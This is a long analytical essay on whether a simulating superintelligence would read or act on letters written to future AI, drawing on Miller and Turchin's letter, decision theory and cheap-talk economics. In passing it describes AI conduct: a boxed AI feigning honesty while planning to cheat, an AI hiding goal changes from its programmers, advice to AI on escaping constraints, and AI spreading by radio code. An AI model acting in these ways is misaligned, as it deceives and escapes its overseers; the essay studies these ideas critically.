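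In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) also expected their AI reader to see the message before it had the power to destroy anyone. They apologised for using its processing power on arguments that might be irrelevant, and explained that they had included more detail than it needed so that human readers could improve the arguments. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the arguments in *Epistle to the Successor*, trying to rely less on human interests and intending the text to end up in the training data of future systems.

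Letters to a future AI can influence it while its developers are still training it, but a simulator is already fully formed, and nobody is training it on our internet. One commenter on the 2023 appeal thought it was too late to argue with a fully formed superintelligence, but saw a small chance that such posts might affect the values of an AI that learned from them. Turchin's young AI is also in a hurry and still needs humans to keep the electricity on, whereas the simulator doesn't need our help or our planet. Humans can also still decide not to build the AI, which is why another commenter suggested pleading with its developers instead. The one advantage of writing to a simulator is that it doesn't have to come across the letter, because its own computer produces every word.

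### What counts as reading

Suppose a man holds up a sign to a security camera, asking to be let in. The camera records the sign, and a motion detector logs that something moved at 3:12. Both devices can work perfectly without a guard ever reading the sign and opening the door.

A simulator can compute, register or heed a letter addressed to it. It computes the letter if the simulation includes the letter's writers and their website in enough detail for the words to exist. It registers the letter if some filter picks it out and stores something about it. It heeds the letter if it takes the contents into account when making a decision.

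In the short story *Maya's Escape*, a character who thinks the simulation hypothesis is a dead end still tries to contact the overseers, with the message "let me out". They will miss it if they monitor the simulation only on a cosmic scale. A simulator that records only totals for each country would miss it too, though it might register eight billion people stopping work to write one. One reader of the 2023 appeal thought that a heartfelt plea from every human who doesn't want to die would be much more convincing than the letter, and such a plea would at least be much easier to detect.

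A filter can also detect a message but miss its meaning. In a discussion of Turchin's message, someone noted that a public collection of training text had included papers from PhilPapers, where he had posted it. When asked about the message, ChatGPT described an article on how humans can be kind to future intelligent beings, with advice on preserving knowledge and thinking long-term. It may have retained little more than the title and made up the rest. A superintelligence would presumably understand the message better if it tried, but an automatic filter that has to summarise a whole civilisation in a few numbers might not.

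### What reading costs and what it is worth

Reading a message would take very little computation compared with running the simulation. By Bostrom's upper estimate, a human brain performs 10^17 operations a second, so ten minutes of careful reading takes 6 × 10^19 operations. His lower estimate for simulating all of human history is 10^33 operations, so one reading takes less than a ten-trillionth as much computation. Even if all eight billion of us wrote a letter, reading them would add less than a tenth of a per cent to the total. If the simulator saves computation by simulating only 10,000 people in full for ten years, one reading is about a five-billionth of the total.

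Checking a letter's claims could take far more computation than reading it. Turchin points out that an AI may need much more computation to answer a question than he needed to ask it. To find out whether it is in a simulation, for example, it might have to simulate other AIs. He concludes that a young AI could save effort by sparing humans and thinking about his arguments later. The simulator can avoid most of this work by reading every letter quickly and checking only the claims that would matter if true.

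A paperclip maximiser doesn't value reading for its own sake, so a letter is worth reading only if it might change one of the simulator's decisions. If a useful letter saved the simulator just one run's worth of computing, reading letters would save more computing than it used as long as more than about one letter in 17 trillion was useful. A letter that repeats what the simulator has already read might still not be worth reading, because the chance that it changes a decision is practically zero.

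The simulator would therefore do best to read a sample. Suppose it runs a trillion histories and one in a thousand produces a letter like Miller and Turchin's, for a total of a billion letters. It might read 10,000, find nothing new in the last 9,000, and stop. It would then know very well what simulated people write to their simulators, but any particular letter would have had a one in 100,000 chance of being read.

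The writer's motives also weaken a letter as evidence. When Turchin (2017) posted *Message to Any Future AI* on the EA Forum, a commenter called its arguments weak evidence at best, since Turchin would argue against exterminating humanity whether or not extermination was in the AI's interest. Suppose 90 per cent of civilisations that would be useful to a simulator write to say so, and so do 80 per cent of those that wouldn't. A letter then raises the odds that its writers would be useful by only an eighth. Turchin replied that some messages don't have this problem. If he offers an AI ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is a reason to expect him to deliver them. The commenter answered that he could be lying.

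A simulator is better placed than a young AI to tell whether the writer of a message means what he says. It has his brain in its memory and can, at least in principle, inspect it. It could also simulate his future to see whether he keeps his promises. If the message contains an argument, the simulator can check it step by step without relying on the writer's honesty.

### Whether the simulator already knows what the letter says

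A commenter on the letter questioned whether a superintelligence that could work out that it needs simulations to learn about aliens would fail to work out what the letter says. The commenter had always assumed it would not, and so had never written such a letter. People had raised much the same objection to the earlier letters. One reader of the 2023 appeal complained that a superintelligence would already know all its arguments. Another, replying in the role of the AI, promised to keep humans around while it was still working out its strategy, but warned that it would eventually think of everything.

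The letter writers partly concede the point. Chakrabarti tells the AI that it is probably familiar with his arguments and able to refute them. The 2023 appeal ends by asking the AI itself to write the most persuasive case for humanity. Rolf Nelson went further in 2007. According to Turchin, he promised that if humans built a friendly AI, it would test copies of hostile AIs in simulations and turn off any that destroyed humanity. He added that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then keep that promise as if he had made it, which left the AI reading his message to work out what the promise was.

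Turchin had answered an early form of the objection in 2017, when somebody proposed simply telling the AI that it might have overlooked some reasons to be benevolent. He said that his message condensed about a year of thinking, so an AI that thinks 100 times faster than he does would need three days to reach the same conclusions, and in a race against other AIs even three minutes is a long time. This doesn't help Miller and Turchin, because the simulator isn't in a race with anyone inside the run. He also answered that an AI can't deduce what people have promised to do, such as carrying out Nelson's tests. This applies to a simulator too, because it could guess that somebody in some run would make such a promise, but it would have to look to find out whether anyone in this run did.

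One of the letter's two authors replied to the commenter that the simulator could indeed fail to learn what the letter says, because it is running trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignoring almost all of their details. He hoped that writing the letter would slightly raise the odds, that it might influence which of several possible acausal bargains comes about, and that taking the initiative might make humans look a little more worth working with. The last two effects don't require the simulator to find the letter, as long as it can tell what sort of people would write one.

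Having trillions of runs would not make reading letters from them much harder. By the figures above, reading one letter from each of a trillion runs would take at most 6 per cent as much computation as a single run. The number of runs does make it unlikely that the simulator reads any particular letter, but this matters only if the letter contains something the others don't, because the simulator may still know what such letters contain from reading others or by guessing.

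The reply is stronger if we treat the decision to write as one that people in many runs make together. If Miller and Turchin have close counterparts in a billion runs, all of whom decide the same way for the same reasons, then they are in effect choosing whether the simulator receives a billion letters or none. The simulator would be unlikely to miss a billion letters, but it could easily predict them, and it would learn nothing from the last that it hadn't learned from the first few thousand. A rare letter might tell it something new, but the simulator would be much more likely to overlook it.

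The objection also has a limit, because it assumes there is something about civilisations that the simulator can't infer without simulating them. Commenters on Dunning K.'s *The Reverse Basilisk*, a post addressed to any AI that finds it or has simulated its author, debated how far such inference could go. One argued that running a program to see what it does is a habit of poor programmers, and that a superintelligence would know everything it wanted to know about its own programs before running them. Others cited Rice's theorem, which proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The first commenter replied that good programmers don't work with arbitrary programs, but write ones they can understand. Another thought that understanding a mind without running it might be much harder than building a convincing simulation,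 since superintelligence isn't omniscience.

The participant's argument is hard to apply to a simulated civilisation. The simulator may have written the laws of physics and set the starting conditions, but the people came from evolution and history, which didn't design them to be easy to analyse. If the simulator could predict them perfectly without running them, it wouldn't run them, and there would be no letter to predict.

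However, some human actions are much easier to predict than others. A prison governor can be sure that many prisoners will ask for early release without knowing what any of them will do once they are out. Similarly, a superintelligence could easily foresee that simulated people will ask to stay alive and say that they are useful, without knowing which of them will build what kind of AI. So the objection seems right about most of the arguments in Miller and Turchin's letter. It is weaker against a letter that reports an unusual fact or an idea that depends on the accidents of one history. Turchin joked that an AI would have to model his mind to imagine his message properly without reading it, which would preserve at least one human being, but if he lives in a simulation, the AI is already modelling his mind.

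Another commenter under the letter noticed a tension in Miller and Turchin's picture of the simulator. If it ignores almost everything, it must be running wasteful simulations that compute every step without trying to understand them. But the favours Miller and Turchin ask for would have to stay out of the historical record to avoid spoiling the results, and a simulator that can arrange this must be following events closely. Their letter therefore needs a simulator that doesn't already know what they have to say but pays enough attention to find out.

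### When it would pay to read

The simulator might look for such letters when checking its results. If the inhabitants notice a real glitch and change their behaviour because of it, the run no longer shows what a real civilisation would do. A sensible filter for this problem would search for people who claim to have discovered their simulator, and it would find Miller and Turchin's letter early. The letter would probably pass the check, because Miller and Turchin reason from the date and the usefulness of simulations, as people in base reality also could.

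A participant in the discussion of *Our Reality* feared that inhabitants who know they are simulated destroy the simulation, so its owners might switch it off or delete anyone who comes too close to the truth. Someone replied that people in real civilisations are in much the same position as we are. Many influential people there may reasonably but wrongly believe that they are simulated, and this could affect which AI they build. A simulator that removed all such beliefs would get the wrong answer about which AI real civilisations build. It therefore has a reason to record how common these beliefs are, especially among AI developers.

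A simulator studying a civilisation would use petitions as a sociologist uses prayers, to learn about the people who make them. It might record a petition's date, how many people read it and whether any of them worked at an AI company. The request itself would matter to the simulator only if it affected events in the simulation. Miller and Turchin's letter might do so if the simulated humans' own AI were trained on it. The letter could then help determine what the simulator learns from the run, even if the simulator never considered whether to grant the request.

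The same participant imagined another kind of simulation, whose owners test whether simulated minds can guess that they are in one and break out. These owners would certainly read what the inhabitants wrote about them. So would a simulator that runs civilisations to collect their philosophical ideas. Miller and Turchin's paperclip maximiser wants to know only what kind of superintelligence we build, so it is the least likely of these simulators to look for ideas in our messages.

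The simulator might still want messages if somebody inside thought of something it had missed. A commenter under *Our Reality* asked which interesting ideas we could suggest to keep the simulator from turning us off, and proposed a temporary pause in AI development, which would make the whole simulation wait. The simulator would notice the pause without reading any message, because it would delay the event the simulator is waiting for, though the pause isn't really information for it. The delay may not bother the simulator much, since a ten-year pause would take about five minutes if it runs us at a million times normal speed.

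### Reasons to leave letters unread

An agent that gives in to threats encourages people to make them, so it may do better to ignore them all. Arbital's article on distant superintelligences describes an AI that imagines a distant paperclip maximiser threatening to do something terrible unless the AI adopts paperclips as its own goal and hides the change from its programmers. An AI that never thinks about distant minds can't receive such a threat. A simulator could likewise refuse to consider anything its inhabitants say about what will happen if it turns them off.

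Such a policy deters threats only if the people who might make them can predict it, and we can't see how our simulator handles messages. We also have little to threaten it with, except perhaps delaying our AI or spoiling its data by behaving unnaturally. A strict filter would mostly catch messages that aren't meant as threats. After the 2023 appeal, which warns the AI that it may be in a trap or a test, a reader quoted Microsoft's Bing chatbot as saying that an AI might take some of the appeal's reasons as threats or blackmail. The reader asked for a rewrite. Warning somebody about a danger that exists anyway is different from threatening to create one. The simulator has to read a message to tell which it is, even if it then refuses to heed it.

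The simulator might also ignore offers of enormous rewards with tiny probabilities. Otherwise anyone could control it by promising enough, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of heaven is worth a life of faith. Turchin considers this objection to his own message and replies that some of his claims aren't improbable, since an AI that accepts Bostrom's reasoning should think it is more likely than not in a simulation. The simulator could agree with this and still ignore a message whose promised reward depends on several further guesses.

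Some letters contradict others. A counter-letter to the 2023 appeal, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, gives reasons not to preserve humanity, or at least not in numbers close to today's, and advises the AI on how to escape its constraints. A simulator that wanted to do as its inhabitants asked would have to decide which of them to listen to.

The most serious risk comes from letters that humans haven't written. *The alien simulation meme doesn't make sense* points out that an AI inside a simulation could guess that aliens were watching and offer them whatever they like in exchange for running its code in their own world. The simulator can avoid most of this danger by stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence. But in the last years of a run, people may write their letters with the help of AI systems that are already very persuasive, so the simulator can't assume that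 every argument signed by a human came from one. If it protects itself by recording only ten bits from each run, it can't store the contents of a letter. Miller and Turchin's letter is about 1,200 words long and would take up several thousand bits even after compression. The simulator could still use one of its ten bits to record that somebody had written to it.

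## Whether the simulator would act on such messages

Suppose the simulator reads every word of Miller and Turchin's letter. It has a reason to respond only if the letter changes something it believes or something it stands to gain. The request must also be compatible with the purpose of the simulation, and granting it must be a better use of the computing power than whatever the simulator would otherwise do with it. Let V be what the simulator expects to gain by granting a request, D the damage to its research, and C the value of the best other use of the computing power. It should grant the request when

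V > D + C.

If that was already true before anyone wrote, the inhabitants would have got their wish without a letter. So the letter matters only if it changes the simulator's decision.

### What humans could offer

Miller and Turchin argue that the simulator has already put resources into simulating us, so continuing would require almost no more. At Bostrom's upper estimate, simulating eight billion brains for another century takes about 2.5 × 10^36 operations, which a planet-sized computer could do in 2.5 microseconds. Even a tiny benefit would justify this if the computer had no other use. But a century at today's population contains about 800 billion years of human life. Turchin and colleagues think that a simulation for studying the origin of AI might reasonably start at the beginning of the twentieth century, and people have lived a combined total of only about 500 billion years since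 then. If ours did start then, another century would take more computing than the whole run so far, so C is at least the value of a new simulation of some other species.

They also argue that continuing the run keeps the simulator's options open. But the simulator could also keep them open by saving the final state and switching the run off, which would need only storage. The inhabitants wouldn't notice the gap if the simulator ever resumed.

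The letter's most interesting argument is that even a superintelligence can have blind spots, which a mind with a different history is best placed to notice. It cites Lan and colleagues, who in 2022 made strong Go programs blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones to the board. One co-author adds that after a stroke his thinking seemed intact, but he still asked relatives he trusted to watch for lapses.

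A simulator that accepts this argument needs variety, which it already has. Suppose each species has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 species notices it is then about 95 per cent. A simulator with records of 10,000 species might therefore keep 300, and a species picked at random would have a 3 per cent chance of being kept. Humans would also have to become much more intelligent to follow the simulator's thinking, and the simulator might pass on its own blind spots when it designed the improvement.

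Miller and Turchin suggest that improved humans could also search the simulator's plans for weaknesses before a real enemy finds them. A simulated superintelligence would be a better test, because the real enemies will be superintelligences, but it would also be more dangerous. Humans might be a safer substitute at first, but so might any of the other species.

The same goes for their offer of practice in diplomacy, with one exception. The simulator may someday meet a superintelligence that serves the species that made it, and might want to rehearse with both. Miller and Turchin add that such a superintelligence would judge the simulator partly by how it had treated species like ours. The simulator could then present a thriving human civilisation as evidence of good treatment. But it could also create a happy population just before the meeting and give it false memories of long kindness,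 so the other superintelligence would learn little unless it could check the population's age.

Reputation with higher-level simulators is different, because the simulator can't earn it by building something better. Anyone watching would judge it by how it treats the inhabitants it already has. But it doesn't know what those judges would want. A commenter under Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) compared them to a God without revelation, and Soares argues that they might just as well reward a paperclip maximiser for pursuing its own goal efficiently, or for making corkscrews. *Karma Tests*, written partly as a reply to Soares, claims that his objections fail against simulators who can tamper with what seems logically true.

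I think this is the letter's best argument for kindness, because ending a run gently takes so little computing that even a slight preference for kindness among the possible judges might be enough. But the argument would apply equally if nobody had written, so it is a reason to be kind to the inhabitants of every run, including those who have never heard of simulations.

### Why saying so doesn't help

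Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. It shows that, in one sense, messages carry more information when the sender and receiver want more similar things. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the facts are, so the receiver learns nothing from the message. "Please don't turn us off" is such a message, because useful and useless civilisations would both send it.

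Inhabitants whose interests partly match the simulator's can communicate some of what they know. Suppose they know how many more years of the run would be useful to the simulator, which knows only that any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The inhabitants always want 10 years more than would be useful, and both sides dislike large errors much more than small ones (in the model, the loss is the square of the error). If the inhabitants could name an exact figure, they would exaggerate it and the simulator would stop believing them. The most they can credibly say is whether the figure is below or above 30, and the simulator then continues for 15 years or 65, the midpoint of the range reported. Inhabitants who know that the figure is exactly 30 want 40 years, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Those with a lower figure therefore prefer 15 and those with a higher one prefer 65, so neither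 group has a reason to lie.

If the inhabitants want their world to continue at least 25 years longer than would be useful, they can't credibly say anything. People who would like it to continue indefinitely are well past that limit.

Humans may still be able to say credibly what they are best at. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer can't trust a claim that both are excellent, but can trust the seller about which is better, because the seller earns the same from each. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Humans could similarly say that they would be better at spotting flaws than at negotiating, whereas Miller and Turchin recommend humans for everything. Even a ranking might be unreliable. Wolitzky warns that such results may not hold if the seller slightly prefers to sell one of the goods, and humans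 might prefer the more pleasant job.

Evidence that the simulator can check is more credible than a bare claim. A letter that contained a valid proof, or pointed out an actual mistake in some plan, would show that its writers were useful in a way that useless civilisations couldn't copy. But we don't know the simulator's plans, so we can't look for mistakes in them. Miller and Turchin count their guess that they live in a simulation, and their guess about who runs it, as signs of ability. These are weak signs, because people in base reality could make the same guesses and be wrong.

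### What a bargain would require

Soares discusses whether humans could make a deal with a paperclip maximiser that they had locked in a box. He starts from the fact that, as in the ore example, logical decision theory doesn't make an agent generous. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to leave the $1,000 in an open one. An agent following logical decision theory leaves the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, but takes the money in both boxes if the predictor has filled the closed one regardless of what it expects.

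Similarly, a deal with humans can work only if what the humans do depends on what the paperclip maximiser will actually do later. If they would release it on a guess, it gets out whether or not it intends to keep its side of the deal, so it won't keep it. The maximiser has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a stronger reason to make its mind look honest to humans while hiding a plan to cheat.

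The simulator's position is even stronger than that of the AI in the box, because nobody has locked it up. Suppose it promises to keep humans alive in return for their work. Let W be what the work is worth, K the cost of keeping the promise, and s how much less likely the humans are to do the work if the simulator is going to break its promise. Keeping the promise pays when

sW > K.

If the work is worth a thousand times what the simulator gives up to keep its promise, s has to be only a tenth of a per cent. The simulator can read our minds, which makes our promises credible, but we can't check its promises because we can't see any part of its mind, so s is practically zero.

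Workers who distrust an employer can ask for payment every week and stop working if it doesn't arrive. This doesn't protect simulated workers, because the simulator can restore the run to a moment before it missed a payment, and they won't remember that it did.

Soares lists other obstacles. The simulator has rivals to humanity in all its other runs, and one of them may offer the same thing but ask for less in return. If it needs 300 species and 10,000 volunteer, it can choose those that ask for nothing. It could also copy one willing person a billion times. Humans would also have to specify what they want. He imagines asking a paperclip maximiser to make us smarter without violating our values, and being told that this leaves out far too many details. The simulator has our brains in its memory and could probably work out what we mean, but it would need a reason to make the effort.

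### Counterparts in base reality

The inhabitants control nothing that the simulator lacks, but people outside the simulation who reason exactly as they do might. Miller and Turchin suggest that humans in base reality who avoided building a paperclip maximiser would make some paperclips if they predicted that the simulator would treat its simulated humans well. If the humans in base reality decide for the same reasons as the inhabitants, then inhabitants who resolve to reward kind simulators are in effect deciding that those humans will do so too.

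Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* gives an example of such a link. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that would simulate her own past millions of times with variations. To prevent endless simulations within simulations, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use it. She values using it in base reality at 1, using it in a simulation at −1, and not using it at 0. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so they will probably decide as she does. If there would be a million of them and she decides to use the program, the chance that she is the real one is about one in a million. Her expected value is then very close to −1, so an evidential decision theorist refuses. A causal decision theorist has more trouble, because using the program looks more likely to kill her the more certain she is that she'll use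 it, so becoming confident that she won't makes it look safer.

The letter's offer relies on the same link. Suppose there are 100 simulated civilisations for every real one, a tenth of the real ones build an AI that shares their values, and 1 per cent of those would reward simulators for kindness. To compensate for running every simulation for another century, each civilisation that gives rewards would have to provide 100,000 times the computation needed to simulate one century. That is a quarter of a second of a planet's computing power, which a civilisation with galaxies could easily spare.

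The difficulty, then, is what each side must know about the other, not the amount of resources. Those rewarding the simulator must know that this particular one exists and predict whether it will be kind, and it must expect them to be able to do so. Soares argues that they could do more good by using the resources at home. With the same quarter of a second, they could run 100,000 centuries of happy people on their own computers. They would reward the simulator only if they cared about its inhabitants in particular, perhaps because those people are so much like themselves. Matolcsi's proposal to reward AIs that spare their makers relies on a similar attachment.

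If the simulator invented us, and no civilisation quite like ours exists outside its computers, we may have no counterparts who could give it resources on our behalf. Even if we do, a letter from a simulation is weaker evidence than a firm decision by people who might control those resources. The simulator could look for that decision in their minds without reading the letter.

### Helping without spoiling the results

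Granting a request can damage the research (D in the condition above). Greene gives the example of researchers who simulate the period before the First World War many times, with different starting conditions, and look for patterns in what caused it. A change that could never have happened in a real history makes a run irrelevant to their question. An unmistakable sign from a paperclip maximiser would be such a change. So would making everyone more intelligent, since more intelligent humans might build a different AI or none.

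Helping a single civilisation does little damage to the survey's results. Discarding one run from a survey of 10,000 raises the typical error by about one part in 20,000. The damage is greater if the simulator helps every civilisation that writes a good letter. Suppose a tenth of civilisations write such letters, and 80 per cent of those would have built a certain kind of AI, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The true figure for all civilisations is then 53 per cent. If the simulator helps the letter writers and discards their runs, it gets 50 per cent, and this error of three percentage points is six times the typical one.

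One remedy is to keep any help out of the historical record. The commenter on Miller and Turchin's letter who raised this condition asked whether the petitioners would agree to live in dark corners that nobody documents, or to give up their blessings whenever they left. A simulator could cure a hermit more safely than someone who writes about AI, because the writer might use a longer life or a sudden fortune to influence the result. So the people most likely to write to the simulator are among the hardest to help discreetly.

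Another remedy is to copy the run and intervene only in the copy. The original then continues undisturbed, and the simulator loses only the computing power used for the copy. Turchin and colleagues mention that a simulator could also rewind a run and correct it after its inhabitants notice a glitch.

If the simulator works in this way, it may have granted a request even when no answer comes. Everyone in the original remembers writing but never gets an answer, while their copies do get one. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator grants letters like this one in a copy, and that we are equally likely to be in either run. If we get no answer, that chance falls only to about 5 per cent. Even if the request is granted in a copy, those in the original still face whatever the simulator had planned for them.

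It would be simpler for the simulator to wait until the run has produced its answer, because it could then do anything to the inhabitants without affecting the data. Contamination is therefore a reason to delay help but not to refuse it for ever, and granting Miller and Turchin's request for a hearing just before the end would not harm the research. The simulator would still have to decide whether anything humans might say at the hearing is worth the computing power, and how to stop them from finishing the superintelligence they were about to build.

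### What would end the run

Greene considers physical tests, where the fear that discovering the simulator would end the simulation applies most clearly. Beane, Davoudi and Savage proposed that if the simulator divides space into a fine grid, the grid might leave traces in the most energetic cosmic rays. Greene compares such tests to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If we find no traces, we learn very little, because a good simulation would look normal too. If we find evidence that we are simulated, the run may no longer be useful as a copy of real history, and the simulator may stop it.

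He gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If physicists had found even a 0.001 per cent chance that it would destroy the world, he thinks, they would have needed extreme rewards to justify using it. Suppose there is a one in three chance that we are in a simulation, a one in 1,000 chance that a test would then reveal it, and a one in ten chance that this would end the simulation. The risk from the test is then one in 30,000, more than three times the risk in his example. But nobody knows the last two probabilities, and if either is a hundred times smaller, the risk is well below 0.001 per cent.

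Slate Star Codex replied that anyone able to simulate a planet could also monitor it, would have learned of the tests from its newspapers years in advance, and could fake the results. The simulators have presumably run other civilisations that thought of the same tests, and they wouldn't destroy every one that invents radio astronomy.

A commenter there imagined the simulator as an overworked graduate student who checks the output days later, after a few automatic tests. Such a simulator wouldn't notice a discovery either. So the danger comes mainly from a simulator between these two, whose filter can detect that something has gone wrong but who has no interest in repairing it. Greene notes that programmers today usually stop and restart a faulty program because this is simpler and safer than modifying it while it runs. A simulator whose runs take microseconds might well do the same.

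Greene's critics doubt that discovering we are simulated would change much. People would still have jobs, wars and a climate to worry about, and many already believe that somebody created the world. A faulty experiment could also convince a real civilisation that it was simulated, so a simulation whose inhabitants reach that conclusion may still be informative. And if simulations contain further simulations, many simulators are themselves simulated, and might be especially curious about what happens when people find out.

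At least one test of whether we live in a simulation has had no obvious consequences. Turchin and colleagues describe an experiment by Alexander that measured random errors in computer memory. If radiation in the simulator's world caused those errors, they should have been equally common wherever the computer was placed in our world. They became much rarer when the computer was underground and shielded from cosmic rays, so their cause seems to be in our world.

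These arguments don't make the letter itself dangerous. Greene exempts philosophical theorising because people in base reality would do it too, and Turchin and colleagues agree that it probably wouldn't end a run. They point out that people had discussed the subject for about 20 years without anything happening. This is weak evidence, since nobody is left to report the runs that ended. The letter's request for an unmistakable sign from the simulator is harder to defend, because such a sign would be the kind of discovery that Greene warns about. Miller and Turchin are therefore asking the simulator both to keep the run going and to do something that might give it a reason to stop. They reduce the risk by asking for a discreet sign, and would reduce it further if they told nobody about it.

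Turchin and colleagues think the most likely reason for a simulation to end is that it needs too much computing power. A new superintelligence inside the simulation would sharply increase that need, especially if it ran simulations of its own, so the simulation may end even if humans build an AI that shares their values. One commenter under *Our Reality* added this worry to a list that already included extinction.

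Delaying AI could therefore prolong the run. But Miller and Turchin expect the run to end too if humans make sure they never build a superintelligence, so a temporary pause is safer in this respect than a permanent ban. The simulator might not wait for ever. Suppose a paused civilisation has an even chance of resuming in each decade. After seven decades, fewer than one in 100 such civilisations would still be paused, and the simulator could record their result as "no superintelligence" with little loss of accuracy. It can't cut off every slow run after a year or two, because its survey would then miss cautious civilisations. A pause might thus gain decades by changing what happens in the simulation, without persuading the simulator.

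### Asking for a painless end

Miller and Turchin ask for a painless end, with anaesthesia or a pleasant final state before it, because they worry about quantum immortality, the idea that each person's experience always continues in some branch of the universe, however unlikely that is. Some of these branches might be full of suffering. Miller and Turchin add that creatures like us would be more likely to reward a simulator that reduced this risk.

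A simulator that rejects the controversial idea of quantum immortality needs to do little, because nobody has time to feel anything if the computer stops between one step and the next. Turchin and colleagues imagine instead that different machines shut down at different speeds and the stars disappear first. Parts of a computer keep working for a few milliseconds after the power is cut. In a simulation that runs a million times faster than real time, five milliseconds is about 83 minutes. In a simulation inside that one, with the same speed-up, it is about 158 years.

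The request may therefore amount to stopping everything at once. Stopping uses almost no computing power and damages no data, so it is the easiest request in the letter to grant. A paperclip maximiser would still need some reason to stop, but a very small one would be enough, and an orderly shutdown may suit it anyway.

### Threats

Inhabitants who can't offer the simulator anything might threaten to spoil its data. A causal decision theorist facing a credible threat gives in whenever doing so would be less bad for it than the threatened harm. A logical decision theorist also considers whether the inhabitants would have made the threat if it were known to refuse such threats.

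*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out one version of logical decision theory, describes a blackmailer who can start a program that will do $1 million of damage unless the victim, Fiona, pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program and sends her a letter demanding the money only after predicting that she'll pay. If the prediction is never wrong, someone who refuses to pay never receives the letter. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying, so Fiona refuses even after receiving the letter. If the mistakes are more common than one in 1,000, paying costs her less.

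Simulated people can't predict their simulator in this way, so some will make threats whatever its policy. Soares argues that an agent can ignore those people too. Giving in gains it nothing if they would carry out the threat regardless of its answer. If it rewarded people for seeming that determined, others would make themselves equally determined. The simulator can also avoid most of the harm by restoring an earlier state of the run or starting a new run.

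The simulator can deter threats without refusing all of them. Suppose the inhabitants would gain 2 units of value from a fair deal and 5 from a successful threat, but would lose 100 from a failed one because they would have ruined their own world. If the simulator gives in 97 per cent of the time, a threat gives them 1.85 on average, so they do better with the fair deal. The simulator would also rarely suffer the threatened harm. This works only if the inhabitants know the policy and can get a fair deal instead.

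A paperclip maximiser also wouldn't give in to threats to make people inside the simulation suffer, because it doesn't care about them, whereas such threats could put pressure on a benevolent simulator.

### Which simulators might grant which requests

A benevolent simulator would need the least persuading. It might move everyone to a better world when the run ends. Greene calls this being "uploaded to paradise" and compares it to speculative theology, because we can't predict the morals of such advanced beings. But if the simulator cares about us and hasn't already improved our lives, it presumably has a reason, and a message from us is unlikely to change it.

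The table compares it with four others: a forecaster that surveys civilisations to learn about rival superintelligences, a trader that wants to bargain with agents it can't reach, a rewarder that tests whether young AIs spare their makers, and a historian that studies the past.

| Simulator | Continue the run | Reveal itself | Improve the inhabitants | End the run gently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | until it knows which AI we build | no, except in a copy or after the result is in | no, unless it wants a few species as testers | perhaps, since it takes almost nothing |
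| Trader | until it knows how our AI would bargain | no, since its partner is the AI and not us | only if our counterparts would pay for it | perhaps, for a small payment from our counterparts |
| Rewarder | at least until the AI has taken the test | not before the AI has committed itself | possibly afterwards, if it cares about people | probably, for the same reason |
| Historian | to the end of the period it studies | no, since this would change the history | no, for the same reason | depends on its morals |
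| Benevolent | probably, or it moves us somewhere better | when this would do more good than harm | when this would do more good than harm | yes |

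## Messages sent to beings who may be simulated

A simulator could contact the people in its simulation without first receiving a message from them, for example by writing on the face of the Moon or speaking to one person in a dream. In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi says he sometimes tries to pray in case the simulators answer, though he doubts that it works. Many people say it works for them, and he thinks it would be embarrassing if they were right and he had never tried.

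### Why a simulator would stay silent

According to *Our Reality*, a simulator that surveys civilisations wants the people it simulates to hold the same beliefs about being simulated as people in base reality do, and would use extra computing power to make sure of it. If a fifth of real AI researchers suspect that they are simulated, about a fifth of simulated ones should too. Telling the simulated researchers the truth would raise that share to nearly all, and a false denial might lower it.

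One commenter there thought the simulators would do better to share what they know, so that we don't build the same AIs as other uninformed civilisations. This makes sense if the simulators are looking for new kinds of AI, but simulators measuring how often each kind occurs would need the repeats.

A simulator might also want to know how people react to learning that they are simulated. Greene argues that this discovery would ruin most historical research, but he makes an exception for simulations designed to study the discovery itself. To measure the effect of an announcement, however, the researcher has to compare runs that receive one with runs that don't, so even in this experiment many inhabitants would not be told.

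In Matolcsi's proposal, the simulators reveal themselves once the AI has passed or failed their test, either to reward it or to stop it. Until then they have little to say to the humans, who aren't being tested. If the AI passes but wants things that the simulators find abhorrent, as some will, Matolcsi would try to negotiate with it. If an AI loved fox hunting, for example, he might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 on condition that it hunted robot foxes that can't feel anything. The simulators would also have something to tell any conscious humans in the simulation, since Matolcsi wants them all to end up glad that they existed, even if that means giving them an afterlife.

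A commenter under *Our Reality* suggested that simulators looking for philosophical ideas might help most civilisations and leave only a few, like ours, alone. Suppose we start out thinking that our simulator is equally likely to be a silent one, who never speaks to any civilisation, or a helpful one, who helps nine in ten. We are ten times as likely to hear nothing if our simulator is silent, so hearing nothing lowers the chance that it is helpful from one in two to one in 11. The chance falls less if the commenter is right that civilisations with help soon reach dead ends. If those left alone last nine times as long, half of the lives in the helpful simulator's civilisations are lived without hearing from it, and the chance falls only to one in three.

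### The proposal to warn aliens

Civilisations can also get messages from outsiders who have never thought about their simulator. Four months after their letter to the paperclip maximiser, Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, proposed writing to aliens. They fear that an AI that takes over Earth will spread by radio, since signals travel faster than ships. Its signals could contain code that recreates the AI on any computer that runs it. Miller and Turchin therefore want humans, while they still control the transmitters, to advise aliens not to run or build anything sent from Earth until they have verified that no malicious AI is in charge here. The message would also propose that everyone treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well.

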